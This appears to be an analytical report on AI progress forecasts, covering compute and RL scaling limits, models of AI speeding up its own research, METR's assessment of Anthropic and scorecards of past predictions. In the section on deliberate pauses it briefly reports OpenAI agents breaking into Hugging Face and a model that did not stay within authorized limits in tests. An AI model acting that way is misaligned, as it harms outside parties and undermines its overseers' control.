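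Two quantities can also rise together without one driving the other. Staff numbers at AI companies, for example, rose over the same years. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. A bigger problem is that METR has since found that the recent acceleration in capabilities did not come from compute, which suggests that something outside this model matters too.

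The projection uses OpenAI's plans for compute spending up to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and assumes that growth continues afterwards at its 2029–2030 rate. On these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

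The delay is longer at 80 percent because more of the doublings fall in the slow period. If a horizon still has six doublings to go when compute growth drops to a third of its former rate, each doubling takes 21 months instead of seven, and the milestone comes seven years late. The researchers found some signs that ε also falls as compute grows, which would make the delays longer still.

OpenAI has since raised its plans. It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and expects data-centre capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If these larger plans postpone the slowdown, each extra year of fast growth removes two years of delay in the example above. But a company that spends more now also reaches the limits of money and power sooner, so the slowdown may come earlier instead.

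Time horizons have also grown faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues used. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of one working week is about two doublings short of a working month. Even if each doubling took 21 months, a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2030, not 2033. Their dates therefore look too late, although the mechanism they propose may still be right.

The paper acknowledges that its model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without needing more chips, because it treats experimental compute as the only limit on better algorithms. If ideas are scarcer than experiments, and AI systems can replace scarce researchers, the horizon could keep rising while compute growth slows.

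### Is each gain getting more expensive?

Even if compute keeps growing, each increase may improve models less. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Toby Ord argued that the gains reinforcement learning could produce with little compute were nearly used up. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning model o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think about each problem raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match the first gain.

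Developers could afford to scale up reinforcement learning tenfold while it was a tiny part of training. If it accounts for 1 percent of the training cost, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 percent. If it costs as much as the rest of training, which xAI's charts suggest was already true of Grok 4, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

That leaves longer thinking, which users pay for every time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the latter being about the same as a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Ord suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were too high, and his sample was small. If the pattern holds, METR's trend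 partly reflects rising spending per task, and what ordinary users can afford will fall further behind it. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he expected perhaps only a little slowing in 2026, since developers still had some room to expand reinforcement learning, and appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of the FrontierMath problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the cost. Epoch also points out that Ord read his slopes off charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more efficient.

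The reply is convincing about costs. If an agent costs ten times as much as a person when it first becomes able to do a job, at those rates its cost would fall to the person's in 12 to 17 months. This matters much more for forecasting when businesses will use AI widely than for forecasting when a capability will first exist. But cheaper access to old capabilities doesn't guarantee new ones, so the reply doesn't settle whether progress at the frontier will slow. The rapid gains of 2026 aren't evidence against Ord's view either, because he expected most of the slowing later.

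### Deliberate pauses

People can also decide to slow down. *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons the trend might not hold. Curves fitted to data on chips or test scores don't account for either.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. A pause in training delays the capability itself, though two weeks is only about an eighth of a doubling at the recent pace. A shelved release leaves a gap in charts of public models even though the capability already exists inside the company.

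Governments can impose longer slowdowns. US export rules bar companies from selling their most advanced chips directly to Chinese firms, though Chinese firms can still use such chips remotely, as LaC News24 notes. Forecasters can mostly ignore these rules if they are extrapolating the worldwide frontier, but not if they are predicting when Chinese companies will reach a milestone.

A forecaster can account for a deliberate slowdown only by adding a separate probability for it. A 10 percent chance each year, for instance, compounds to 41 percent over five years. The yearly chance may not be constant, however, because OpenAI stopped in response to what its models had become able to do. If other companies and governments react the same way, a pause becomes more likely as the capability trend continues.

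## What happens to the trend if AI speeds up its own development?

AI that does AI research could speed up the trend, while tight budgets, power shortages and deliberate pauses would slow it. Nearly all the data behind the trend come from years when people did the research with little help from AI, so the fitted slope reflects how fast people could improve AI. If AI now adds a growing amount of research effort, that slope is too low, and extending it gives dates that are too late.

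A forecaster can't simply add AI's contribution to the old trend, though, because that trend depended on growing human effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At threefold a year, a company of 2,000 people would have nearly half a million after five years. Once hiring slows, part of AI's work will only replace the lost growth in human effort.

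### When does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and his co-authors start from the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms, in which more research effort speeds up progress but each advance makes the next one harder to find. They then let AI's capabilities add to research effort. This creates a loop, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is a product:

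loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. When progress is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The return is lower when ideas get harder to find more quickly.

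Suppose that the loop has a strength of 0.5 and that a company gains one extra point on a capability index by buying more chips. The better model makes research more productive, and the resulting algorithms eventually add another half point. That half point leads to a further quarter, and so on, for a total of two points. As long as the strength is constant and below 1, it follows from the model that

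long-run rate of progress = rate without feedback ÷ (1 − loop strength).

| Loop strength | Long-run rate compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25× |
| 0.4 | 1.7× |
| 0.6 | 2.5× |
| 0.8 | 5× |
| Above 1 | Keeps accelerating |

Above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI makes progress accelerate even if the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed. Below 1, feedback only multiplies the progress that growing inputs would have produced anyway. If growth in staff and compute halves, progress eventually halves too, so the limits on money and power still constrain it.

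AI could also give research a one-off boost. If it doubles research effort once, progress speeds up for a while, then falls back to its old rate as ideas get harder to find. Later milestones still arrive earlier, by the time effort would otherwise have taken to double. The stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, so if total effort grows at that pace, the gain is about seven months.

These cases are hard to tell apart early on because each begins with faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even a fully automated laboratory can slow down if returns to research diminish quickly enough. They are replying to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Returns to research have diminished in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has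 required ever more effort.

The loop's strength can also change. Suppose training has two parts that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55 percent of the original. Even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50 percent, so progress stalls until AI learns to improve the other part. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which the loop is strong for a time and then weakens. Research could also run short of compute for experiments, or of people with the judgement to choose them.

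### How strong is it now?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would accelerate itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the gain since coding agents came out at about 9 percent per point. This is a loop strength of about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They add that the gain has been increasing, so the loop could pass the threshold soon.

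Both numbers are uncertain. The 15 percent depends on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers disagree about. One can roughly reconstruct that figure by assuming that research effort grows 3.3-fold a year, as the stock of chips does, and using Ho and colleagues' estimate of how algorithms affect capability.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain needed per index point | Loop strength at a gain of 9 percent |
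|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 28% | 0.35 |
| 10× | 14% | 0.64 |

Both yearly gains are published estimates for the whole training process. If the lower one is right, the loop is little more than a third of the way to sustaining itself.

The 9 percent figure has a different weakness, since engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up research by the same proportion. Cunningham and colleagues also left out of this estimate a slower loop in which more capable AI earns more money that pays for more chips. Including it would make the estimated feedback stronger.

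### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides the most direct evidence so far. METR staff examined Anthropic's confidential data from 12 August to 29 October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, and records of how much employees used AI. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

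METR's main published result was a 1.9-fold speed-up in progress since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR staff disagreed about how to interpret all the evidence they saw. Most of those on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. A milestone four years away at the old pace would be two years away at double the pace, just over three years at 1.3 times, and 16 months at three times.

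METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the present speed-up. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began. Employees told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

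METR does not seem to have found what it expected. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How far can outsiders rely on it?

The estimated speed-up varies with the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, they exaggerate the speed-up. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which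 case some of the recent gain is catching up.

Public data show a much smaller change. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the top score on Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024. Unreleased models explain some of the difference. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

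Progress can also speed up for reasons other than feedback. Epoch AI analyzed models from 2023 onward and found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. These brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore double the slope even if people do all the research. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but a new training method could still be the cause.

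Anthropic employees report a much larger effect than METR found. According to The Indian Express, users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence because it comes from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

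The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because staff who work faster may still have to wait for experiments. If staff really were 12 times as productive and AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a further doubling of their productivity would speed up progress by only about 16 percent.

Code output is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. He notes that others at METR disagree. AI may well write longer code than people do.

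METR's work is hard to check, mainly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. This is Brinsa's main complaint in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), which also compares what Anthropic said in public and in private. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

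Anthropic's published claim was more modest than its internal one, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it exaggerated its progress before selling shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. In the same statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

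### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This is consistent with attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Applying the same split to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4.

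Daniel Kokotajlo had made their most aggressive forecast less than three months earlier, with under a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. He had also given a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. After METR's report, all the forecasters expected one in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

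They reached these conclusions using several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Extrapolation of how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 | Recent speed-up, and staff reports for the December date |
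| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's ratings of its own research tasks |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | The assumption of a software-only singularity |
| Exponential extrapolation of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff reports |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. The straight-line method assumes that this skill keeps improving at the recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation. Much of the revision therefore comes from replacing the old slope with a steeper one, and a forecaster could accept it without believing in a runaway feedback loop. The revised date is also not very sensitive to the size of the speed-up. If the September date assumes 1.9 times the old pace and the true figure is 1.3, the remaining ten months become about 15, which moves the date to early 2028.

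The February date depends on a more questionable step, in which the forecasters ran their existing model many times with different parameters and kept only the runs that matched METR's figure. If the model is sound, the 4 percent chance it gave to a speed-up of at least 1.7 should count against that figure. Evidence would raise that chance to 50 percent only if it were 24 times as likely under a speed-up of at least 1.7 as under a smaller one. METR's evidence is probably not that strong, since it gives a range of 1.3 to 3 and relies on a guess about how much to attribute to AI. If the model is wrong, its few most extreme runs are a poor guide to what happens next. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because many of the fastest runs had started from a lower level and grown too quickly.

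Lifland and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They wrote the post quickly, call their account of why the model failed highly preliminary, and include the simpler methods partly as a check on it.

### How independent are the methods?

The methods agree fairly closely, with dates that span about 16 months. But nearly all of them rely mostly on the same evidence, METR's findings and Anthropic's records of its own work, so an unusual year at one company would shift most of the dates in the same direction. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if a software-only singularity occurs. Because the model assumes the singularity, it can't support the claim that one is under way.

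The records are also short. The faster pace in METR's data goes back only to October 2025. By Lindy's law, a pace that has lasted 13 months has an even chance of lasting until December 2027 and a 40 percent chance of lasting until mid-2028. The pace could either speed up or slow down, and a stronger feedback loop would make the forecast dates earlier.

Anthropic's record of automation levels is shorter still. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" under 1 percent of its AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August, as rated by its own models. If the February figure was 1 percent, a straight line through the two points reaches 100 percent in February 2028, while a logistic curve reaches 90 percent in early 2027. Six months of data is too little to tell which curve the trend follows, and reaching either level would not be the same as having a Superhuman AI Researcher.

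Staff-reported uplift gives the latest date, even though it is the measure most likely to be exaggerated. Lifland and colleagues think that an exponential may be too conservative, since it doesn't allow for automation speeding up progress further, but that the self-reports may be too optimistic. The first error would make the date too late and the second would make it too early, and there is no reason to think they cancel.

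### What does the November evidence change?

Cunningham and colleagues finished their paper in September, before METR's assessment appeared, but their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining is compatible with the doubling METR has since found. In their model, a lasting 1.7-fold speed-up corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.4, and the wider range of 1.2 to 2.4 corresponds to strengths of about 0.2 to 0.6. All of these are below the threshold for a self-sustaining loop, and the upper end matches their September estimate.

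The comparison would be more reassuring if the faster pace had already stabilized. The formula gives the long-run rate, which research may take years to reach, and AI's contribution has become large only recently. If the speed-up attributable to AI grew from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, it is still rising, and the present figure may understate the loop's strength. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

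METR's findings justify forecasting a steeper trend for the next year or so and a higher probability of self-sustaining acceleration, but they don't show that such acceleration has begun. The next year of data should be more informative than the last. If the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, Anthropic's pace would level off at perhaps two or three times the old rate, and would slow again if compute growth slowed. If the loop is self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising even if compute growth slowed. A temporary spurt could look self-sustaining for a while, so a forecaster would also want to know which parts of research AI is improving and how much more those parts can improve.

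AI could also speed up progress on some capabilities more than others. METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, and its main measure favours work that is easy to verify. Cunningham and colleagues show how progress could accelerate on such narrow tasks without accelerating on broader ones. For instance, AI might become excellent at making training code more efficient while its judgement about which research to pursue improves at the old rate. The index would then record the whole speed-up, but a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs that judgement, would arrive later than a forecast based on the index would predict.

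## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of a forecast of AGI in 2030 or of an Automated Coder in 2028. Most of the forecasts whose dates have passed were made one to three years in advance and concern benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons.

A test of forecasts is fair only if the forecasters fixed the question before anyone knew the answer, the deadline has passed, and someone compares the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming no change or extending the trend. Few published scorecards meet all three conditions. Checking benchmark forecasts for December 2026 in October, for example, will tend to find too many underestimates, because the record score on a benchmark can only rise. A forecast that is too low can fail months early, but one that is too high can't fail until the deadline passes.

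### The plain trend

METR's original trend had the time horizon doubling every 207 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes in late February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out about 345 days later, in early February 2026. The trend therefore predicts

60 minutes × 2^(345/207) ≈ 190 minutes.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, nearly four times as long as the trend predicted. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, 13 months after the model did.

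METR revised its tasks and methods between the two estimates, but even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, a little over five hours, is well above the 190 minutes the trend predicted. The trend was clearly too slow, though the exact size of the error is unknown.

A forecaster in February 2025 could also have extended the faster pace of the previous year. A doubling time of 4.5 months, the starting value in *AI 2027*'s model, gives a prediction of just under six hours for Opus 4.6, which is still too low but much closer.

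### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress for the year. Respondents could also give an 80 percent interval, a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. Most respondents had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

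| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
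| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and the intervals were only slightly too narrow on average. But fewer than 40 percent of respondents gave intervals, and those who did may have thought harder than the rest.

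The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this score was above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered earlier. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. The combined median was accurate because these errors nearly cancelled. OpenAI measured the 24 percent itself, and Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7 percent.

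Two of the other results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and some newer, untested models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the outcome partly refer to different tests.

Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the low Cybench forecast. Some respondents cited the test's difficulty instead of extrapolating from past scores, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would suggest dangerous hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected scores to rise along the steep part of an S-curve to nearly 90 percent, but they reached only about 81 percent.

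Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median estimate was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. These three forecasts score 0.26. Three questions are a very small sample, but respondents clearly did better at forecasting benchmarks than at forecasting what the benchmark results would lead to.

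The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, since the companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives $19 billion, which is far too low, so extending the usual growth rate failed here too. But on public concern, assuming no change would have been much more accurate than the median forecast.

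### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and expected it to progress quickly. Two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) included a wider range of people. One was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at forecasting world events. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

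| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. Better language models drove all four results, so the results are not independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four.

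Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group expected. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also forecast that machines would capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and superforecasters forecast 32 times as much. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better record on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about their own field's technology more than insight into AI.

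FRI also runs a panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. In a wave that opened on 20 April 2026, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

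The panel's error was partly about what models could already do. METR had tested Mythos Preview in March, so a model with that horizon existed before anyone answered. The medians also imply a slow trend. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, almost exactly METR's original figure. With the 131-day doubling time that METR published in January for models since 2023, the forecast would have been 5.8 hours.

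### Cotra's early correction

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year. The longest 50% horizon was then about five hours, and she calculated that the long-run trend would take it to just under 20 hours by the end of December. Because recent progress might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20 percent chance that the horizon would stay below about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40.

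Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours within weeks. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She didn't trust the 12-hour figure because its interval was so wide, and gave more weight to results on the hardest tasks. METR had 19 tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four that it solved reliably.

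Her correction was another forecast, made ten months before the deadline, so it doesn't count as a resolved miss. Later evidence suggests it was in the right direction but perhaps slightly too large. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached a horizon of about 40 hours, a working week, in September, which is already at the top of her January range. If the horizon keeps doubling at the reported rate of every 3.6 months, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December. However, METR's newer, more open-ended tasks aren't the kind she had in mind.

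Other forecasts for 2026 have failed early in the same way. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counts a forecast about video games as falsified by June, when an AI system finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 part of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It compared how fast each quantity had moved with the pace in the scenario. Overall, actual progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

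The average depends on how the forecasters grouped the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, which had stayed mostly on pace. The forecasters thought these were less informative about AI's abilities than the others, so they averaged within each category before combining the results. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The forecasters explained their choice, which made their own scenario look worse.

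The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, or 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph they had originally published. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the forecasters later raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90 percent.

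*AI 2027* described its forecasters' most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median forecast. Events should usually unfold more slowly than in such a scenario, so being too fast is less of a failure than it sounds.

Company leaders also tended to predict milestones too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks 11 prominent predictions and counts five as settled. The only success is an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four failures are Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, and a much older one by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would become obsolete. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which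 are probably bolder than average.

Vague wording makes such claims hard to grade. The Ledger marks Altman's claim as missed, but the *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own statement that AI would "function more like employees" in 2025 as fairly accurate. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) reports that Amodei made his claim in March 2025 with a six-month deadline. As evidence that the claim failed, it cites studies that found AI tools slowed programmers down. But those studies didn't measure the share of code that AI writes, which is what the claim was about.

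The deadline for at least one forecast of AGI itself has passed. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a harsh critic of Amodei's company, reports that Amodei put AGI two to three years away in August 2023. The three years ended in August 2026 without general agreement that AGI had arrived.

### Todd's comparison

Todd compared several groups of forecasters in October 2026 and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic, and they were off only slightly. Developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

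He took many of his questions from FRI's panel, which he joined in August 2025, and others from an article on AGI he published that March. He compared each forecast with the latest known value. Of his own five panel forecasts, he counts three as within his stated range and two as much too slow. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94 percent by September. He expected a score of 23 percent by the same date on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but the best score passed 53 percent a year early.

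This record is honest, but it is a loose test because Todd judged the forecasts from his article himself and says they weren't formal. Most of the panel forecasts were for the end of 2026, so the problem with early checks applies. His two misses were final by October, but his revenue forecast of $225 billion could not yet be counted as a miss, though he thinks it may be too high. His choice of questions also matters. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, so *almost everyone* doesn't include them.

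Todd's most striking example is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't yet validated it, which could take years, but Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd himself had given only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

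Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an older analysis for Open Philanthropy, found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Its author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

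So the evidence supports Todd's claim for benchmarks, mathematics and AI companies' revenue, but not for everything people forecast about AI. His ranking of the groups is also weak evidence of skill. The groups that did best on benchmarks were largely those that had expected the fastest progress. Because progress was fast, they would have done well whatever their reasons.

### Did extrapolation beat judgement?

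The most direct comparison comes from FRI's 2022 tournament, which scored forecasters against a rule that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They would look less impressive on AI questions alone, where assuming no change would have been very inaccurate.

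Extending the recent trend predicted time horizons better than extending the long-run trend, which did badly. The panel's experts did no better than the long-run trend, and Cotra's judgement improved on it only slightly. Todd says his own forecasts were off because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends. He had also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as a small step, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

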